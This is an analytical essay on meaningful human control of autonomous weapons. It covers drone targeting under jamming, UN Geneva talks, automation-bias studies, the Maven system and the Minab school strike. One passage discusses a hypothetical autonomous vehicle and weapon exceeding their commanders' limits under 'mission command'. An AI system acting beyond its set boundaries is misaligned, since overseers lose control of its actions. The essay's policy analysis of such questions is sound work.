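| Time to decide | Several minutes to study the picture before launch, and enough seconds to abort while the link lasts | No function listed |
| Means to stop | An abort signal, and a timer that ends the search if the link fails | Human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes that enable manual control |
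| Records | The last picture, the classifier's output and the software version | Records of target selection data and logic |
| A named person answerable | The officer who signs the launch order | A design that lets commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" |

The bill is strongest on features that engineers can build into a weapon. It would keep the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and make it more specific. But an operator can have a display, a stop button and a complete log without knowing how the weapon fails or having time to act.

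People writing requirements can easily overlook how much time the crew have to stop an attack. If the drone recognises a vehicle from 1 km away and flies at 40 metres a second, it hits the vehicle 25 seconds later. If the picture and the abort signal together take five seconds to travel, the crew have 20 seconds to decide whether they are looking at a tank or a tractor. The Army could give them longer by having the drone circle before attacking, but the enemy would also have longer to shoot it down.

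A requirement for supervision and manual control is hard to apply to a drone that the Army expects to lose contact with. If the bill requires operators to be able to supervise the weapon throughout an attack, the drone can't comply. If the bill requires only a link that works until the enemy jams it, the requirement adds little in the conditions for which the Army wants the drone.

Keeping records is also difficult, because the drone would have to transmit its data through the same jamming before it destroyed itself. If the data got through, it could show what the camera saw and how the software labelled it, but not fully why. Investigators could still use it to distinguish a classifier's mistake from a commander's, which they often couldn't do from the physical damage alone.

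### The tanks that scatter

In Just Security's hypothetical, a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier scatters before the brigade's drones arrive. Whether the drones may then hunt the individual tanks depends on what the operator approved and how much of that approval still matches the facts.

A tank that drives at 30 km/h for 20 minutes can be anywhere within 10 km of where it started, an area of about 314 square kilometres. That is more than three times the area of the Army's ten-kilometre square. After five minutes, the area would be only about 20 square kilometres. It grows with the square of the time, so an approval becomes outdated at an increasing rate.

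The weapon's legal category may change too. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva expert group said in September 2026 that a "specific group of targets" in its draft means a grouping determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. Once the tanks scatter, a drone can no longer recognise them by their formation. Unless it has tracked one tank the whole time, it can only look for vehicles of the right type, and it might find a tank that was never in the formation. It would then be operating as an autonomous weapon. The chair also stressed that the definition depends on what a system can do, so a drone with this ability might be covered even before the tanks scatter.

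The law of war also requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and establishing which person or object the weapon will attack.

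An operator who has picked a specific target can complete all four tasks before launch. When the weapon searches for any member of a category, Sari argues, the duty to verify continues after activation, because there is no particular object to verify until the weapon finds one. Sari reads the ICRC as requiring the operator to finish verification before launch. Under that requirement, the commander must know enough about the area to be confident about anything the weapon might pick. On Sari's view, the machine can do some of the verification, so its error rate helps determine whether the commander did enough.

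The operator in the tank case verified the formation. An enemy tank usually remains a military objective wherever it drives, so that verification mostly still holds after the tanks scatter. But the operator also had to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and made that judgment about tanks in one place. If a tank is now parked beside a clinic, the drone could identify it correctly and still carry out an unlawful attack. The drone might also find one of its own side's tanks, which could not have been in the original formation but could easily be within 10 km of it.

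The drones therefore shouldn't hunt the individual tanks under the original approval. If a link still works, the operator can look at a new picture and choose targets again. Without a link, the drones could hunt the tanks only if the commander had approved it before launch, after checking the whole area for civilians and friendly troops, and had specified the type of vehicle, a boundary and a time limit. That would be an order for an autonomous attack, and the Army could give it only to a drone it had tested and approved for that use. Otherwise the drones should abandon the attack, even though the tanks may later kill soldiers. That risk is a good reason to plan for this situation in advance.

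Fixed targets make meaningful human control much easier. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could continue after losing the signal. Parked aircraft don't usually move in the few minutes a drone needs to reach them, so the operators' choice was unlikely to go out of date.

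### Is control already spread across many people?

Debates about human control often focus on one operator at the moment of attack. Hepworth and colleagues object that people in a hierarchy decide to deploy any autonomous weapon, so a chain of human responsibility is always present. They reject the idea that autonomy creates an "accountability gap".

NATO's procedure for planned attacks supports part of this argument. As Sari describes it, political leaders first decide which sets of targets commanders may consider. Intelligence staff then identify and study candidates. Others check the quality of the intelligence and whether each candidate is a lawful target under the rules of engagement. Commanders then rank the approved targets and assess the likely harm to civilians. An autonomous weapon usually takes over only a few tasks near the end of this process. Britain made a related point in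 Geneva, warning that focusing too narrowly on one moment in a weapon's life would miss other controls that keep its use lawful.

But under the same procedure, whoever carries out the attack must confirm just beforehand that the object in view is the approved target. This is one of the tasks a target-hunting drone takes over. The check is also the last chance to notice that earlier information was wrong or has gone out of date, as it had in the tank case. People who made twenty careful decisions the day before couldn't have known that a bus would drive into the square just before the attack. When troops attack a target that appears unexpectedly, they compress the earlier steps, so more depends on the final check.

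A chain of command also doesn't guarantee that anyone in it knew enough. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This goes too far if it means that nobody can be blamed for launching an uncontrollable weapon, since the launch may itself be the wrongful act. The argument is more convincing when responsibility is shared among a designer, a tester, an analyst and a commander, who can each have acted reasonably on what they knew. The tracing condition addresses this by requiring at least one person to have both the knowledge and the responsibility. An army could meet it by having the officer who signs the launch order also sign a statement that they have read about the drone's known faults.

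### Does control defeat the purpose of autonomy?

Hepworth and colleagues also think it seems paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict them to preserve human control. An enemy can jam the link an operator needs, and waiting for a person gives up the machine's speed. Singapore raised the same problem in Geneva about a proposed text that would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate replied that air defences may have only seconds to stop an attack, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully.

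This is a strong argument against requiring constant supervision of every weapon. It is much weaker against limits that people set before launch, because those work without a communications link and don't slow the attack. For example, a drone confined to one area for 20 minutes can still find a tank there on its own.

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing control with "meaningful human command". They borrow from mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. A commander would give a machine an intent, some limits and an acceptable level of risk, and the machine would act on its own within them.

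A fictional story about an unarmed robotic vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to a hospital illustrates the idea. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and orders the vehicle to consult before making any change that would add more than 5% to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle easier to see, it slows down and reports that this adds 2–3%. It then meets a fallen tree. The detour would add 7%, so it asks for permission, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway because the soldier could die if it waited, and the commander approves when the report later arrives.

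Most people would want the vehicle to do this, but a weapon that behaved the same way would be alarming. If the drones in the tank case had orders not to leave their square, and crossed the boundary to serve the commander's deeper aim of destroying the formation, nobody could approve or cancel the result afterwards. The expert group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), would also rule this out. It recommends that states ensure that an autonomous weapon can't significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention.

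Mission command also relies on the people who receive the orders. The paper's own comparison of mission command's principles lists mutual trust as inapplicable to machines and commander's intent as only partly applicable. A human lieutenant can weigh the reasons against exceeding an order and be held accountable for exceeding it. As Richard and colleagues found with AI agents, "follow the commander's intent" is also too vague for a separate program to enforce.

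The proposal is more useful if the machine can choose how to act within limits it cannot change. A drone could choose its route, height and speed, while a separate monitor kept it inside its square and ended its search on time. Hepworth and colleagues credit the term "meaningful human command" to Devitt, who in 2023 proposed something closer to this. Devitt's directives, modelled on the instructions patients leave for their doctors, would set out in advance which well-bounded actions a system may take in a range of situations. One for the drones might read: "If the formation breaks up, attack only tanks still within 1 km of its last position, and otherwise abort."

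### What governments accept

Governments have moved closer to agreeing that people must play some role, but not to agreeing on what that role is. In December 2025 the Geneva draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 the chair had changed this to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old wording could suggest continuous human control over the weapon. Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" before both "control" and "judgment".

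Participants in the same session disagreed about how much the measures require. The ICRC insisted that limits on targets, area and time, and a means of deactivation, are all required for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. Canada didn't regard the measures as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. Turkey put on record that the text doesn't require constant direct human control and creates no new legal standards.

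The experts' report, adopted by consensus on 4 September, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final text dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The chair also removed a paragraph that covered manufacturing. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the last days of the talks, shows that the chair did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have.

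Removing the words "reliability" and "predictability" matters for testing, because a commander can't anticipate a weapon's effects without evidence of how it behaves. The chair said the agreed text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. Governments could read a duty to test into that requirement, but those that dislike the duty can now argue against it more easily.

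Supporters of a treaty had hoped the November review conference would start formal negotiations. In September, 76 states backed them, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), even though it has more reason than most to want drones that work under jamming.

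The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The group now has to produce a text, not just hold more discussions, but the mandate postpones the decision that has divided governments for more than a decade. Russia's position shows how difficult agreement will be. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate called human control important but wanted each state to decide its forms and methods, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions, but it wouldn't bind countries that refused to join.

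Some armed forces are reconsidering their own rules. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". At the Geneva talks three months later, Britain said that maintaining human judgment was critical. The two positions are compatible if a person can exercise that judgment by approving a type of target and an area, then letting the weapon choose individual targets.

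The revised US targeting doctrine, under which humans monitor actions that AI initiates, moves in the same direction. Monitoring would meet the requirement for a means to stop those actions only if the monitors had enough information and time to intervene.

After the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement after the talks included that agreement. China said in its account that the countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent's version would permit almost any weapon discussed here, because "involved" could describe an officer who approves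 every target or one who only chooses the area where a weapon may strike.

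## Do human operators catch the machine's mistakes?

Requiring an officer to approve every target prevents errors only if the officer notices which targets are wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, makes this less likely. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on the machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

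### Experiments with aircraft recognition

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's and practised five times with feedback. They then had either ten or seven seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they saw an opinion attributed to a teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the opinion was right and whether they described the teammate as extensively tested or still in testing.

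Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after getting advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the differences are modest, and few people were at the top of the scale; only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

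Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because about half the advice was right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to switch when a well-tested AI disagrees. The study therefore shows how much people rely on machines, but not how often that reliance causes mistakes.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured errors more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds where the AI was wrong and participants could have found the right answer by checking the picture.

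Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of these cases and civilians in 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4–12.1% and 15.0–21.3%, don't overlap. The paper also gives lower rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right.

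Military training may explain the difference, though the researchers say they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. They were also better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with the civilians' 52%. And they were students earning a little course credit rather than officers in a war.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. If soldiers adjust their trust to what they hear about testing, honest test results could make them better reviewers. But the "extensively tested" adviser in the experiment was right no more often than the other one, so a supplier that exaggerated its tests could mislead the same soldiers.

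Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials for both groups. This figure is hard to accept because the AI was right in only about half the trials, which would mean aversion in around 90% of the trials with correct advice. The count probably includes trials in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

Reviewers in a real war may do worse than these participants. The experiment's AI was wrong about half the time, but an army would only use a system that was usually right, and people tend to check reliable systems less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The aircraft test also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after getting advice.

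### What makes a review work

To catch the machine's mistakes, a reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the machine. Suppose a targeting system mistakes 2% of civilian buildings for military ones, and a reviewer working from separate pictures mistakes 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only 0.1% of civilian buildings. If the reviewer instead reads the same faulty record that the system used, the review may catch almost none of the system's errors. More reviewers using the same record wouldn't help much either.

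Software design also affects whether people use that information. According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs get users to question the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The software could therefore require the reviewer to classify a building from a recent picture before it shows the system's answer, which would make it harder to approve the answer without looking at the picture.

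Training should cover the system's typical mistakes, such as confusing tractors with tanks in smoke. Commanders could also plant a few false targets in each day's list and count how many the reviewers reject. This would keep reviewers alert and give the army a measure of how often they catch errors, which it rarely has.

A heavy workload can make human review ineffective. If 1% of a system's targets are wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 targets in a shift will see about one error. After weeks in which almost every target is correct, the reviewer may start approving them by habit. Review is also likely to become a formality if officers must justify refusals but not approvals.

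### Seven minutes per target

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data sources to help American commanders find and choose targets. According to figures Steckler cites, it raised the military's capacity from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then to 5,000.

The time available to review each target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the minutes each one works, divided by the number of targets. Together, fifty reviewers who each work twelve hours a day have 36,000 minutes.

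| Targets a day | Minutes per target with 50 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 30 minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 360 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 42 |
| 5,000 | 7.2 | 209 |

Reviewers would have 7.2 minutes per target only if nobody took a break and one person checked each target. If two people checked each target separately, each would have 3.6 minutes. Fifty reviewers is an assumption, and the real number could be lower, since saving staff is one of Maven's attractions. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army corps using Maven needed twenty people to match the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Twenty people reviewing 5,000 targets would have less than three minutes for each.

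But the military attacks far fewer targets a day than the 5,000 the system can process. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 342 a day. If the fifty reviewers checked only those, they would have about 105 minutes for each. On the first day, when the United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets, they would have had at most 36 minutes for each, though planners had prepared many of those targets in advance.

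Reviewers could also spend more time on doubtful targets. If they gave 4,500 routine targets four minutes each, they would have 36 minutes for each of the remaining 500. This works only if they can tell which targets are doubtful. A building that has been on file as a military base for years looks routine, so the software should also flag targets whose records nobody has checked recently.

### The school in Minab

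On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) is the fullest public account of how this happened, and draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017, walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. A 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and staff at US Central Command, which ran the attack, entered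 it into Maven with that label. Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day.

People then approved it. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the available reporting doesn't show that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack. In American practice, a target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, so several people could have stopped the strike.

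Officials, the manufacturer and outside investigators explain the failure differently:

- **Old data.** The database was wrong, and the analyst's correction never reached it.
- **Haste.** The White House wanted an overwhelming first blow. Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken hours.
- **Too much trust in Maven.** Some Central Command staff expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.
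- **Staff cuts.** Hegseth had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site.
- **Recklessness.** A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and hadn't adequately verified it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said American forces knew of a substantial risk that they were hitting a civilian building.

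The evidence for old data is the strongest, because anyone can see the site's changes in commercial satellite pictures. The claims about haste and trust in Maven come from anonymous officials, who may want to spread the blame. The UN mission's account could be compatible with the officials' claims, since a report that a commander was present would seem more credible if the database listed the building as military. But the mission judged the failure to be worse than negligence. The State Department rejected the mission's findings, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

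More review time alone might not have saved the school. The database entry listed it as a military facility, however long a reviewer studied it, but a reviewer who spent five minutes with a recent satellite picture might have noticed the playground. The civilian-harm teams used to make this kind of independent check routinely, though it was not mandatory, and the officials weren't sure that it would have raised enough doubt about the site.

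If staff did wait for Maven to warn them about old data, they made an error of omission, the kind the West Point experiment couldn't measure. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. No public figure appears to exist for how many it misses, and staff who rely on it too much could repeat the original mistake.

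Nobody has published a final count of the deaths, and sources disagree. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and Steckler puts the toll at over 175 children and teachers. The UN experts counted at least 178 civilian deaths in two strikes, including 22 in the city of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab.

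The Pentagon's full investigation began in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. By September, officials were saying the full investigation had been almost complete for months. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

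### When people overrule a correct machine

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to O'Connor, later investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew within range of enemy aircraft. Kahn and colleagues add that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 made the opposite mistake by trusting a wrong classification.

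An ordinary reviewer can also add more errors than they correct when a system is usually right. Suppose a system identifies 10,000 objects and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 80 of the mistakes but overrules 2% of the 9,900 correct answers, which is 198. There are now 218 errors instead of 100. To improve overall accuracy, the reviewer would have to overrule less than about 0.8% of the correct answers.

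But some errors matter more than others. If the 10,000 objects are all proposed targets and the reviewer can only cancel attacks, wrong attacks fall from 100 to 20, but the reviewer also cancels 198 legitimate ones. Many commanders would accept that trade near a town. A reviewer is much more dangerous with the power to order an attack on something the machine has classified as civilian, as the Vincennes crew did.

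A safer rule would require both the person and the machine to agree before an attack goes ahead. If Kahn and colleagues' account of the Vincennes is right, this rule would have saved the airliner. It wouldn't have saved the school in Minab unless the machine had checked a source other than the database. The rule would also cause more missed targets, and it could be too slow for a crew under attack.

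In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos describes a more recent human error. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one of them nearly lost his sight.

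Every source agreed, but they may not have been independent. The snipers and machine-gunners could have been watching the same movement, and the intercepts would have made all of them expect an enemy. The platoon had air support, good radios and elite troops, so better equipment and more experience can't be relied on to prevent this sort of mistake.

Ramos still argues that people should decide whether to kill in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and Ramos thinks soldiers can judge intent and context in a way that software can't. This is plausible for scenes like that one, but human judgment failed in the firefight, and Ramos admits that AI might have changed the outcome by comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. The firefight is therefore better evidence for giving soldiers a second, independent check than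 for leaving the decision to a person or a machine alone.

### What it costs to wait for a person

Pilots told Steckler's sources that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Permission takes longer when the rules of engagement are more restrictive. A lorry driving at 30 km/h travels 2.5 km in five minutes and 30 km in an hour. If permission took an hour, the 20-minute search limit suggested earlier would force the Army's tank-hunting drone to end its search before its crew got an answer.

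Some of that hour may be spent looking for civilians and some waiting for a busy officer. Only the search for civilians can prevent errors. No public figures appear to exist on how many wrong strikes the longer waits prevented or how many soldiers died during them. Crews under attack can usually return fire without asking for approval. Steckler asks whether an autonomous weapon could ever count as acting in self-defence, and notes that the rules of engagement needed to answer this don't exist yet.

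Jamming can make human approval impossible, not just slow. Horowitz told Schneider that some Ukrainian drones can finish an attack on their own if they lose their data link in the last kilometre. If the pilot chose the target before the link failed, a person has still approved it, but nobody can cancel the attack if a bus pulls up beside the target. If the drone loses the original target and selects another from its library of permitted targets, nobody has approved the new one.

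An army could order its drones to abort whenever they lose contact. If the enemy jams six flights in ten, a unit would need to launch 25 drones, on average, to complete ten attacks. The extra launches may be justified near a village, where a pilot might see something that the drone's classifier would miss. On a road with enemy armour and no civilians, the rule would waste drones and prevent few errors.

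In missile defence, people often can't decide in time. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 km away, flying at 800 metres a second. It will arrive in 25 seconds. If the ship's defences need ten seconds to aim and fire, the crew has 15 seconds to decide. If five missiles arrive together, the crew has three seconds for each, which is too little to check a classification. Requiring approval for every shot would risk the ship without giving the crew a real chance to catch mistakes.

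The crew can still make a useful decision before switching a gun like the Phalanx to automatic fire, when there is time to think. The operator can first check whether friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby, then switch the automatic mode off once the attack is over. But the earlier check can't correct a misclassification once the gun is firing.

### Which human roles reduce errors?

The same job can be a safeguard in one unit and a formality in another.

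| Role | Reduces errors when | Mostly assigns blame when |
|---|---|---|
| Updating target records | Corrections reach the database that planners use | Notes stay in a separate system |
| Approving each target | The reviewer has independent information, enough time and the freedom to refuse | The reviewer sees only what the machine used, or has a few seconds |
| Setting limits before launch | The commander knows the area and the weapon's faults | The commander signs a standard order without that knowledge |
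| Supervising an attack | The link works and the operator has time to stop the weapon | The enemy jams the link, or the attack is over too quickly |
| Checking results afterwards | Staff use the findings to fix data, software or training | An inquiry names a culprit and nothing else changes |

Public debate focuses most on human approval of each target, but this is among the easiest human roles to turn into a formality, because an army can keep requiring a signature for each target while raising the number of targets. Approval works best for fixed targets, which give staff time to obtain separate information. For a drone that is expected to lose contact, or a gun that fires within seconds, people can prevent more errors by setting limits beforehand.

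Assigning blame has some value because an officer who expects to answer for a strike has a reason to ask for a newer picture. After the firefight in Afghanistan, Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. But the threat of blame can't help an officer when no newer picture is available. It also weakens if nobody is held to account, and nine months after Minab, the Pentagon had not publicly named anyone responsible.

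Checking results afterwards may be the most neglected human role. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. Lewis thinks that whether a person or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". If staff had compared a sample of their older target records with new satellite pictures after each campaign, they might have learned before the next war how many of the records were wrong.

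## Do safeguards make soldiers, suppliers and the public more willing to accept autonomous weapons?

Besides preventing errors, testing and human authority might help armed forces adopt autonomous weapons sooner. Steckler argues that trust in AI systems will ultimately determine how widely people use them. Delivering a drone six weeks early saves no time if the unit doesn't use it. Soldiers can leave a weapon behind, companies can refuse to supply its technology, and voters can press governments to restrict it, so showing that safeguards speed adoption requires evidence about all three groups.

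### A captain's software update and the Army's Shadow drones

In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. Steckler, who heard this from one unnamed defence official, blames the lack of doctrine and training for such software. Steckler doesn't say what the software did or how thoroughly the Navy had tested it. A captain expecting missile attacks has good reason to postpone any new software, with or without AI. The case therefore shows that a commander can delay a system that is ready to install, but it doesn't show that more testing would have changed the captain's mind.

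The Army's experience with the Shadow, a surveillance drone that soldiers fly remotely, is better documented. In Iraq in 2006, an aviation brigade paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. Its commander said this raised the share of successful missions from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat that result by putting Apaches and Shadows under one command, choosing the Shadow partly because soldiers already knew it. By then the drone had flown hundreds of thousands of hours, mainly gathering intelligence for ground brigades.

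The pairing failed anyway. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Its controls were also poorly integrated into the cockpit, which gave busy helicopter crews more to do. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat zones. One company commander said they had "more reliable and lethal" surveillance aircraft available.

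Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, told Steckler that infantry units had seen the drone as a "valued asset", while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Both were judging the same aircraft, so the difference probably came from how useful it was to them, not from how much it had been tested. The Army could have discovered the problem through realistic trials with Apache crews in bad weather, but those trials wouldn't have made the crews want the drone. We also can't tell from this case how soldiers feel about a machine that chooses whom to attack, because people flew the Shadow.

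The Army kept the pairing until 2025 and was still publishing papers praising it in 2024. In 2021 it had named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the idea. Official enthusiasm is therefore a poor measure of trust. Counting how often units choose to take a system with them would be more informative.

### Does testing itself increase soldiers' trust?

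In the West Point experiment by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, cadets followed an AI adviser more readily when told it had been extensively tested. A reputation for testing can therefore increase soldiers' trust, at least in an exercise that lasts a few seconds. But the cadets were deciding whether to follow advice on a screen, and they might be more cautious about taking a weapon into battle.

Ukrainian units adopted drones after far less formal testing, with approvals taking as little as two weeks. They badly needed the weapons, and one soldier told Steckler, "We only stand thanks to drone pilots". Pilots could also see which models failed, so their own experience partly replaced the test reports used elsewhere.

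Ukrainian forces have been slower to accept full autonomy. Steckler reports that Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and that fully autonomous systems haven't spread because people still outperform them and failures would have more serious consequences. Soldiers also have a harder time learning to trust a weapon through use if nobody can see what it does, so the crew of the Army's hypothetical tank-hunting drone would depend more on test results than a Ukrainian pilot does.

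People can also trust a system more than it deserves, as they did with the "extensively tested" adviser at West Point and, according to some officials, with the Maven targeting software before the strike on the school in Minab. After the interview with Horowitz, Schneider thought that generals who trust their dashboards too much are more dangerous than killer drones.

Honest testing should sometimes make soldiers less willing to use a weapon. If trials show that the Army's drone mistakes tractors for tanks in smoke, crews ought to stop launching it in smoke, even though that would count as slower adoption. They might then use it more confidently in clear weather.

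### What people in nine countries accept

In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. It surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) analysed the answers in *Beyond Killer Robots*.

| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
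|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Analyses satellite images to find supply routes | Identifies potential targets for future air strikes |
| Makes recommendations in combat | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests options for attack |
| Acts autonomously | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people on average rated the non-lethal uses higher than the lethal ones and rated the autonomous lethal system lowest. That system's average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89, so most of these publics were uneasy about such a weapon but not clearly against it.

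Support for the lethal uses fell as the AI took over more of the decision, which suggests that human supervision makes people more willing to accept these systems. But the autonomous lethal system was the only one of the six that killed anyone outright and the only one described as ruling out human intervention, so the survey can't separate the effects of these two differences. The survey also described a defensive system, and a drone that hunts for targets might have received less support. None of the descriptions mentioned testing, so the results don't show whether testing would reassure anyone.

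The best predictor of support for military AI was a favourable view of AI in general. On average, people who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher rated the six uses 0.45 points higher, while people who scored one point higher on a scale of hawkishness rated them 0.17 points higher. Moral opposition to machines that make life-and-death decisions barely predicted support for the six uses combined, but it did predict lower support for the autonomous lethal system.

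People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The researchers suggest that some respondents may fear AI because it is powerful and therefore want their own country to have it, but the survey can't test this explanation.

These are correlations, but they suggest that everyday experience with AI may affect public support more than rules about weapons do. Jungherr and colleagues also cite earlier work that found some people object to autonomous weapons on principle, while others would judge them by their results. Good test results could persuade only the second group. The researchers did not measure whether public opinion changes what governments buy.

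### Anthropic's refusal

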